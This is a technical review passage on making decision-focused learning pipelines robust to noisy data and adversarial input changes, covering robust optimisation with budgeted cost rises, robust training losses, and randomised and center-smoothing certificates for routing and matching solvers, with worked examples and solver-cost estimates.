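Several "robust" losses for decision-focused learning deal with unreliable data and don't assume an attacker. Regret compares a decision with the best one in hindsight, which may have been best only by luck. If a usually congested road happened to be clear on the day the data were recorded, training penalises the model for avoiding it. According to *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), Schutte and colleagues (2024) replaced the hindsight benchmark with a robust one. This makes the estimate of regret more reliable when data are limited, but an attack, unlike noise in the records, is chosen to push a decision over a border.

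*Learning Deterministic Surrogates for Robust Convex QCQPs* (2023) addresses decisions that must be made too quickly to solve a robust optimization problem. It uses the robust problem only in the training loss, and the deployed system solves the non-robust version.

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, also keep the ordinary solver. They give more weight to high-regret cases during training, to reduce the average regret over, say, the worst 10% of cases instead of over all of them. They report much lower regret in those worst cases on knapsack, portfolio, shortest-path and scheduling problems, provided that some options have rarer and more extreme costs than others.

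A decision rule that minimises extreme regret can choose an option with a worse worst-case outcome. In an example from Mandi and colleagues, one route always takes 30 minutes. Another takes 5 minutes when a tunnel is open, which happens one time in ten, and 40 minutes otherwise. The steady route has the better worst case, 30 minutes against 40. But its regret, the time lost by not taking the faster route, is 25 minutes when the tunnel is open, while the other route's regret never exceeds 10. Minimising regret in the worst tenth of cases therefore selects the route that is slower nine times out of ten, though an ambulance service would probably want the steady one.

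Neither aim covers attacks on inputs that caused no regret in training, because these inputs get little weight even when they are close to a border.

### Solving for a set of possible costs

Robust optimisation changes the decision rule so that the solver picks the solution with the lowest worst-case cost over a set of cost vectors that might be true, rather than the one with the lowest cost under a single predicted vector.

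Suppose the true cost of each item e can exceed its prediction ĉₑ by at most dₑ, independently of the other items. The worst case for any solution is then that every item in it reaches its maximum cost. The solver can therefore minimize the worst-case cost by solving one ordinary problem with costs ĉ + d.

This has a clear benefit when predictions may be wrong by up to dₑ in either direction. Let x be the truly best solution and x̂ the one that the robust rule picks. Then

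c·x̂ ≤ (ĉ + d)·x̂ ≤ (ĉ + d)·x ≤ (c + 2d)·x,

so the regret is at most 2d·x, twice the possible error on the best route. Under the ordinary rule, the regret can be as large as d·x + d·x̂, which includes the possible error on the chosen route. An attacker can exploit that by making a very uncertain road look cheap. The robust rule charges for the uncertainty in advance.

The rule doesn't help with an assignment problem if all the dₑ are equal, because changing every cost by the same amount doesn't change the best assignment. To benefit from the rule, the defender has to know which costs an attacker can change most.

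Assuming that every cost rises at once can be too cautious. For example, an attacker who files false traffic reports may be able to affect only a few roads. Bertsimas and Sim (2003) studied the case where at most Γ costs rise, and showed how to find the best solution by solving at most n + 1 ordinary versions of the problem, where n is the number of cost variables.

For a given solution x, the worst case adds the Γ largest rises among the items that x uses. The total can also be written as

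the minimum over θ ≥ 0 of Γθ + Σ (ĉₑ + max(0, dₑ − θ))·xₑ.

Each θ gives an upper bound on the worst-case total rise along a route. The bound is Γθ plus the part of each rise that exceeds θ, and it is exact when θ is the Γ-th largest rise on the route. The solver therefore only has to try zero and the values among the dₑ. For each θ, it solves an ordinary problem with adjusted costs, then adds Γθ.

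Take the routes with edge costs (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.6). The possible rises are (2, 0) on the two-edge route and 0.3 on every edge of the three-edge route, and Γ is 1:

| θ | Added charge Γθ | Two-edge route | Three-edge route | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The robust choice is the three-edge route because it has the lowest worst-case total, 4.9, compared with 6 for the two-edge route. If nothing rises, the three-edge route totals 4.6, which is 15% more than the two-edge route's 4.

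Three solver calls are enough here because three edges share the same rise. If every cell had a different rise, a 30-by-30 Warcraft map could need 901 shortest-path calculations per decision, and an assignment of 100 items to 100 others could need 10,001. That may be acceptable for a fast algorithm, but not for a travelling-salesman problem that takes minutes to solve. Limiting the number of rises also suits false reports better than altered images, because altering an image can change every predicted cost.

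### Why worst-case regret is harder

An operator may prefer to limit regret instead of cost, so that the system doesn't reject a good route merely because of the worst case. The two aims can lead to different choices. If all the cost increases in the example can occur together, the two-edge route costs between 4 and 6, and the three-edge route between 4.6 and 5.5. The three-edge route has the lower worst-case cost, but its largest regret is higher, at 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 compared with 6 − 4.6 = 1.4 for the two-edge route.

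Checking the worst-case regret of one route is easy. The program raises the costs on that route to their upper values, leaves all the others at their lowest, and finds the best alternative with one solver call. Choosing a route is much harder because each candidate has its own worst case. The worst costs for the two-edge route are the best for its rival, so no single table of adjusted costs works for both. In a large graph, routes also share edges, and raising the cost of a shared edge makes both the candidate and the alternative more costly. When costs range over intervals, finding the path with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, although finding an ordinary shortest path is easy.

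### Training a predictor for a robust solver

Two papers from 2026 use the robust decision rule in the training loss as well as in the solver. If an operator trained a predictor in the usual way and switched to a robust solver afterwards, the predictor would have learned to support a decision rule that the system no longer uses.

Both assume that the true costs lie within a Euclidean distance λ of the prediction. The worst-case cost of a decision x is then

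ĉ·x + λ‖x‖.

A route with k edges has norm ‖x‖ = √k, and every one-to-one assignment of n pairs has norm √n, so the extra term can't change which assignment is chosen. The term matters more when the decision can be split. With λ = 1 and the two routes above, the robust solution sends 74% of the traffic along the two-edge route and 26% along the other, which a freight company can do but a single traveller can't.

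In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) try to protect decisions against errors in the input features. Their predictor is linear, so a feature error affects the costs through the model's coefficients. To keep the mathematics manageable, they replace this with an error added directly to the costs. They argue that the two errors are close if the coefficient matrix is nearly an identity matrix or at least preserves lengths. Their experiment has 5 features and 30 costs, so its matrix can't be close to an identity matrix.

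Their training loss compares the robust rule's decision with a benchmark, the decision the same rule would make given the true costs. If the prediction is within λ of the truth and the robust solution is always unique, a surrogate for this loss is at most 2λ times the length of the benchmark decision. The guarantee doesn't cover how much worse the benchmark is than the best decision under the true costs.

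Caunhye and colleagues also state that the surrogate is convex, but this doesn't hold for the loss as they define it. With λ = 0 and two roads whose true costs are 0 and 1, the loss is 0 while the better road has the lower predicted cost and jumps to 1 when the predictions tie, which a convex function can't do. The convex program in their theorem searches over all allowed decisions, whereas the loss is defined by a search over only those that are optimal for the prediction. The convexity result appears to apply to the broader search.

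In the main test, 10 units of goods flow through a random network with 10 nodes and 30 edges. Random errors could change each feature to anywhere from zero to six times its true value. Across 100 corrupted data sets, the average regret was 10.3 with robust training and 32.5 with SPO+. On a network twice as large, the averages were 7.8 and 28.6. A pessimistic predictor, which used the highest cost each edge might have, did worse than SPO+ on the smaller network, with regrets mostly between 38 and 85.

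These gains are large, but the experiment favours a model that ignores its inputs. According to the published formula, each true cost varies randomly around a fixed average that doesn't depend on the record's features. A model that always predicted this average would do as well as possible, and corrupted features wouldn't affect it. The formula for test regret also uses the ordinary solver for every method, so the gains seem to come from the training, not the robust decision rule.

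Tan and colleagues use the quadratic form of the penalty and minimise ĉ·x + (γ/2)‖x‖². They prove that every solution of the problem with λ‖x‖ also solves this one for some γ, and vice versa. The first section used the same quadratic term to obtain a training gradient. Most methods drop the term after training, but Tan and colleagues keep it in the deployed system.

If the term is kept, the decision moves by at most a/γ when the predicted costs move by a distance a, so a tiny change in the costs can't cause a sudden switch. This bound requires the set of allowed decisions to be convex, so it doesn't cover a rule that must return one whole route or pairing. Rounding a fractional decision to a whole one would bring the sudden switches back.

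The convex surrogate loss used in training has the right minimiser only if γ isn't too large. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the limit is 1.5, so the surrogate leads to the best robust decision with γ = 1 but not with γ = 2, even with unlimited data. They also prove that, as γ grows, a predictor trained on the robust loss itself needs fewer records to approach the performance of the best predictor for the same robust rule. However, a large γ can make even that best predictor's decisions poor.

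Their experiments compare four combinations on transport and portfolio problems: least squares with the ordinary solver, SPO+ with the ordinary solver, SPO+ with the robust solver, and robust training with the robust solver. On transport problems with 60 features and 100 costs, robust training with the robust solver had the lowest median regret with 80 to 140 training records and about matched the best method with 160. Its advantage grew with the number of costs and with how badly a linear model fitted the data. With only 50 costs, or when the data were truly linear, it did about as well as the two SPO+ methods. It often made better decisions than SPO+ despite larger prediction errors.

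The comparison with SPO+ and a robust solver is the most informative because the two methods differ only in training. It supports training for the decision rule that the system will use. But the experimenters chose γ from values between 0.000001 and 10 based on performance on unattacked validation data. This can result in a very small γ, which improves ordinary decisions but gives little protection against an attack.

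### Performance, solver calls and designed attacks

| Method | Performance without attack | Solver work | Test against a designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Cost 1% to 36% higher when training on decision cost | No extra solves with reused gradients, otherwise eight times as many in training | Yes, gradient attacks and an exact attack on 15 cases |
| Mandi and colleagues | No reported loss on standard data | One ordinary problem per decision | No, rare random costs |
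| Caunhye and colleagues | Test regret given only for corrupted features | One convex problem per decision if the robust rule is used | No, random feature errors |
| Tan and colleagues | Equal or better in most tests | One quadratic program per decision | No, random noise in the costs |

Only adversarial training was tested against an attacker, and that test did not include a combinatorial solver. The robust decision rules have mathematical guarantees, but these hold only if the defender has chosen a large enough set of possible costs.

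A fair attack on a robust rule would target the totals that the rule compares. In the example with Γ = 1, these are 6 and 4.9, and the routes differ in five edges, so the robust choice cannot change if every predicted cost moves by less than 1.1/5 = 0.22. The ordinary rule's radius was 0.12. But if the two-edge route's largest possible rise were 1 instead of 2, the totals would be 5 and 4.9, and the robust radius would be only 0.02. A robust rule over whole routes therefore has its own decision boundaries, which may be closer to the predicted costs than the ordinary rule's boundaries are.

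An attacker can also exceed the limit on the number of rises. If all three edges of the three-edge route rise by 0.3 and the two-edge route stays as predicted, the robust choice totals 5.5, although a route totalling 4 was available.

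## Adding noise to smooth the solver and certify its output

Even a robust decision rule has borders where one route abruptly replaces another. Random noise can smooth these transitions and support a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated size alters the output by more than a stated amount. If designers add the noise to the raw input, it passes through both the network and the solver, so the guarantee can cover the whole system. A guarantee based on noise added to the predicted costs covers only the solver.

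### Noise on the costs

The perturbed optimiser of Berthet and colleagues, introduced in the first section as a training method, averages the solver's answers over noisy costs ĉ + εZ. A route's share of the average is the probability that the noisy costs fall inside that route's cone in cost space. A small change in the predicted costs moves only a little probability across the borders between cones, so the average changes smoothly.

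Berthet and colleagues also bound how fast it can change. For standard normal noise, the derivative of the average solution with respect to the costs is

average of x*(ĉ + εZ)·Zᵀ/ε

Let R be the length of the longest solution vector, which is √k for a route with k edges. With n edges in the graph, the typical length of Z is √n. A change of Euclidean size a in the costs therefore moves the average solution by at most

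R·√n·a/ε

so doubling the noise halves the bound.

Take two routes with two edges each, no edge in common, and totals of 4 and 4.02. An attacker moves every cost by 0.01 in the worst direction, which reverses the totals, and an exact solver switches routes. The averaged solution behaves like this:

| Noise ε | First route's share before | Share after | Change in average solution | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
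| 0.01 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1.37 | 5.66 |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 0.016 | 0.057 |

A complete switch from one route to the other has size 2, so the bound in the first row is useless. The bound is also looser than necessary on large graphs. Only the part of the noise in the direction of the attacker's change matters, so for normal noise we can replace √n with about 0.8. On a Warcraft map with 144 cells, this makes the bound 15 times smaller.

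More noise leads to worse decisions. For the routes with costs (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.6), noise of ε = 1 sends 39% of the traffic along the worse route and raises the average predicted cost by 0.24. With ε = 0.1, the increase is only 0.002. Berthet and colleagues prove that the extra cost grows at most in proportion to ε.

The same noise also smooths less as the scale of the costs grows, the problem that Spitzer and Sanson address in training.

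### Why rounding brings the jumps back

At ε = 1, the averaged solution in the example puts about half a unit on each of the four edges, so a single traveller can't follow it. Averaging pairings has the same problem, since it can match someone half with one person and half with another. Berthet and colleagues show that the average never reaches a corner of the allowed region, so it is never a single route or pairing unless only one is possible.

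Suppose the system returns the route with the largest share. When the attack lowers the first route's share from 50.4% to 49.6%, the system switches to the second route. With two routes and normally distributed noise, rounding to the larger share always gives the route that the solver would have chosen without noise.

The system could instead solve the problem once with random noise and return that route. The attack then changes the probability of each route by only 0.8 percentage points, but the traveller's route is close to a coin toss even without an attack. If the system reuses the same noise before and after the attack, the route changes for only 0.8% of possible draws. But an attacker who learns the draw can add it to the costs and attack the system as an ordinary solver, with a border where the route switches.

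Berthet and colleagues designed the method for training. In their experiments on image classification, ranking and Warcraft routes, they measured accuracy and tolerance of noisy labels but did not test resistance to an attacker.

### Noise on the input

For a classifier, randomised smoothing adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of the input, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, build on a bound that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. If the top class has probability p, then after any change of Euclidean size e it still has a probability of at least

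Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The top class keeps its majority as long as e is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, that limit is 0.64. The bound holds for any network, however complicated, because it depends only on how much the noise around the original input overlaps with the noise around the altered one.

Each route could count as a class, but noise can then spread the votes over too many classes. A 30-by-30 grid has about 30 quadrillion corner-to-corner routes, even counting only those that move right or down. Matching can have the same problem. Suppose a matcher matches 200 keypoints that form 100 lookalike pairs, and noise swaps each pair independently 10% of the time. The most likely matching comes up only once in about 38,000 runs, so 10,000 noisy runs will probably never produce it, even though a typical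 run gets 180 of the 200 keypoints right.

Voting on each edge separately doesn't solve the problem. If three routes that share no edges each win a third of the draws, no edge has a majority and the vote produces no route. Kumar and Goldstein describe a related difficulty in certifying a segmented image pixel by pixel. The uncertainty accumulates over the pixels, and large images often contain ambiguous ones. According to *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier certified defences assume one-dimensional predictions.

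### Certifying a distance from a central solution

Center smoothing guarantees that the output stays close to where it was. The designer first chooses a distance between outputs, such as the number of edges in which two routes differ. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. Run the whole system on n noisy copies of the input. Keep the output with the smallest median distance to the others as the centre, and note the radius around it that contains half of them.
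2. Run the system on n fresh copies and check that about half of the new outputs fall within that radius. If too few do, return no answer.
3. Run it on m more copies and measure each output's distance from the centre. Let R be the distance that covers a share q of them.

At Kumar and Goldstein's usual settings, the share q is slightly more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + e/σ), which is about 87% when the attack size e equals σ and about 98% when e is twice σ. With at least 99% probability, no input change of size e or less then moves the centre by more than 3R.

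The proof treats "within R of the old centre" as a class and uses the classifier bound to choose q large enough that more than half of the noisy outputs stay in that class after the attack. The best new centre also has half of the outputs within a radius no larger than R. These two groups must overlap because their combined share is more than 100% of the outputs, so the two centres are at most 2R apart. The bound rises to 3R because the first step finds only an approximately best centre.

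The centre is always one of the outputs the system produced, so with an exact solver it is a valid route or pairing. But the output can still jump from one solution to another. If noise on the input divides the draws almost equally between two routes that differ in four edges, R is 4 and the certificate allows a difference of 12 edges, which is no restriction at all. If 90% of the draws give the same route instead, R is 0 when e equals σ, and the certificate guarantees that the route won't change.

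In the example with 100 pairs of lookalikes, the centre would probably have one or two pairs swapped. For e = σ, R is 14 or 15 swaps, so the certificate allows 42 to 45 swaps. A bound that loose would be of little use to someone who needs to know which person is which.

An operator who cares about cost can define the distance between two routes as the absolute difference between their total costs under a fixed cost table. Kumar and Goldstein's proof still applies, because it needs only symmetry and the triangle inequality, and this distance has both. A switch between two routes of nearly equal cost then counts as a small change, however few edges they share. The table mustn't depend on the input, since an attacker who changes the input could then change the table too.

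### What the certificates cover

In one test, Kumar and Goldstein certified the box that a face detector draws. They measured distance as 1 minus the overlap ratio and tried attack sizes from 0.1 to 0.5. When the attack size was twice σ, the median certified distance over 50 images stayed below 0.2, so for a typical image, the box drawn after an attack must overlap the original box by at least 80%. The smoothed boxes also overlapped closely with the detector's usual ones, which suggests that smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly.

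An attack size of 0.5 is smaller than it sounds because it limits the Euclidean size of the change to the whole image. A 12-by-12 Warcraft map is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers between 0 and 1. Nobody would notice if every number changed by one of the usual 256 brightness levels, but that change has a size of about 0.65, so a certificate for 0.5 would not cover it. The certificate would cover larger changes to individual numbers if they were confined to a few pixels.

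The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so an operator who certifies that system but deploys the original network and solver has no guarantee. It also limits only how far the output moves, so a system that already picks a bad route can have a strong certificate for it. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks.

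### Counting the solver calls

Center smoothing runs the system 2n + m times for each input. Kumar and Goldstein's default settings are n = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, which comes to 1,020,000 runs. The face detector needed 20,000. In a system that ends in a solver, each run includes a solver call:

| Time per solver call | 20,000 calls | 1,020,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 20 seconds | 17 minutes |
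| 1 second | 5.6 hours | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 14 days | Almost two years |

These times assume the solver calls run one after another. The draws are independent, so several computers could share them, but a travelling-salesman problem that takes a minute to solve would still be impractical for most uses. Choosing the centre also requires comparing every pair of outputs, which means about 50 million comparisons when n is 10,000.

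Fewer runs are possible, but with the same error rate and safety margin, the formulas require n to be at least about 1,200. Because q can't exceed 100%, the last step needs about 160 runs when e equals σ and about 9,400 when e is twice σ. The minimum total is therefore about 2,600 runs in the first case and 11,800 in the second. With so few runs, R is close to the largest distance in the sample, so the certificate is weaker. The decision radius often takes only a few solver calls, but it covers only changes to the costs and doesn't account for the network.

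One could in principle apply the algorithm to a network followed by Dijkstra's algorithm or an exact assignment solver. Kumar and Goldstein's main experiments covered face detection, image generation, dimensionality reduction and image reconstruction, none of which involves such a solver.

Exact optimization can also produce a certificate, without sampling. Xu and colleagues computed the worst permitted input change exactly for 15 power-system cases, using a system that ended in quadratic programs. This certified that no permitted change could raise the cost further. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) survey the use of exact solvers to verify learned models. They report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but they still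 consider scale an important obstacle. Exact verification avoids sampling error and added noise, but it requires a mathematical description of every layer, whereas center smoothing requires only the outputs.

### Guarantees for graph matching

Matching complicates the use of noise because the system takes two inputs. If an attacker can alter both photographs, the noise has to cover both, and e limits the combined change. The distance between matchings also needs care, because center smoothing gives a weaker guarantee when that distance violates the triangle inequality, and it can tolerate only a limited violation. If the direct distance between two outputs can be up to twice the total distance through a third, the certified distance rises from 3R to 10R. *Robustness Certification for Structured Prediction with General Inputs via Safe Region Modeling* (Shao, Wang and Yan, 2023) addresses outputs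 compared by a semimetric, a measure of distance that may violate the triangle inequality.

Zhang's dissertation on attacks against multiple graphs obtains its guarantee without noise, using a network called ERNN with a Lipschitz constant of 1. In each layer, the weights can stretch a change by a factor of at most 1/K and the activation function by at most K, so a change never grows as it passes through the network. Zhang uses polar decomposition, a matrix method, to keep the restricted weights close to the original ones. The restriction still reduces matching accuracy, and Zhang designed the activation function to limit that loss.

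One run of such a network is enough, because there is no noise to average out. Suppose the matching costs are distances between the features of nodes in two graphs, and the attacker alters only one graph. Changing the input by s then changes each cost by at most s. An exact assignment solver therefore returns the same pairing as long as s is smaller than the decision radius.

Edge edits use up this allowance quickly. If the network takes the adjacency matrix as its input, adding or deleting one edge flips two entries between 0 and 1, a change of size √2. Fifty edits have a combined size of 10. The network also can't keep enlarging the radius by spreading its features farther apart, because the same constraint limits how strongly it can respond to real differences between nodes.
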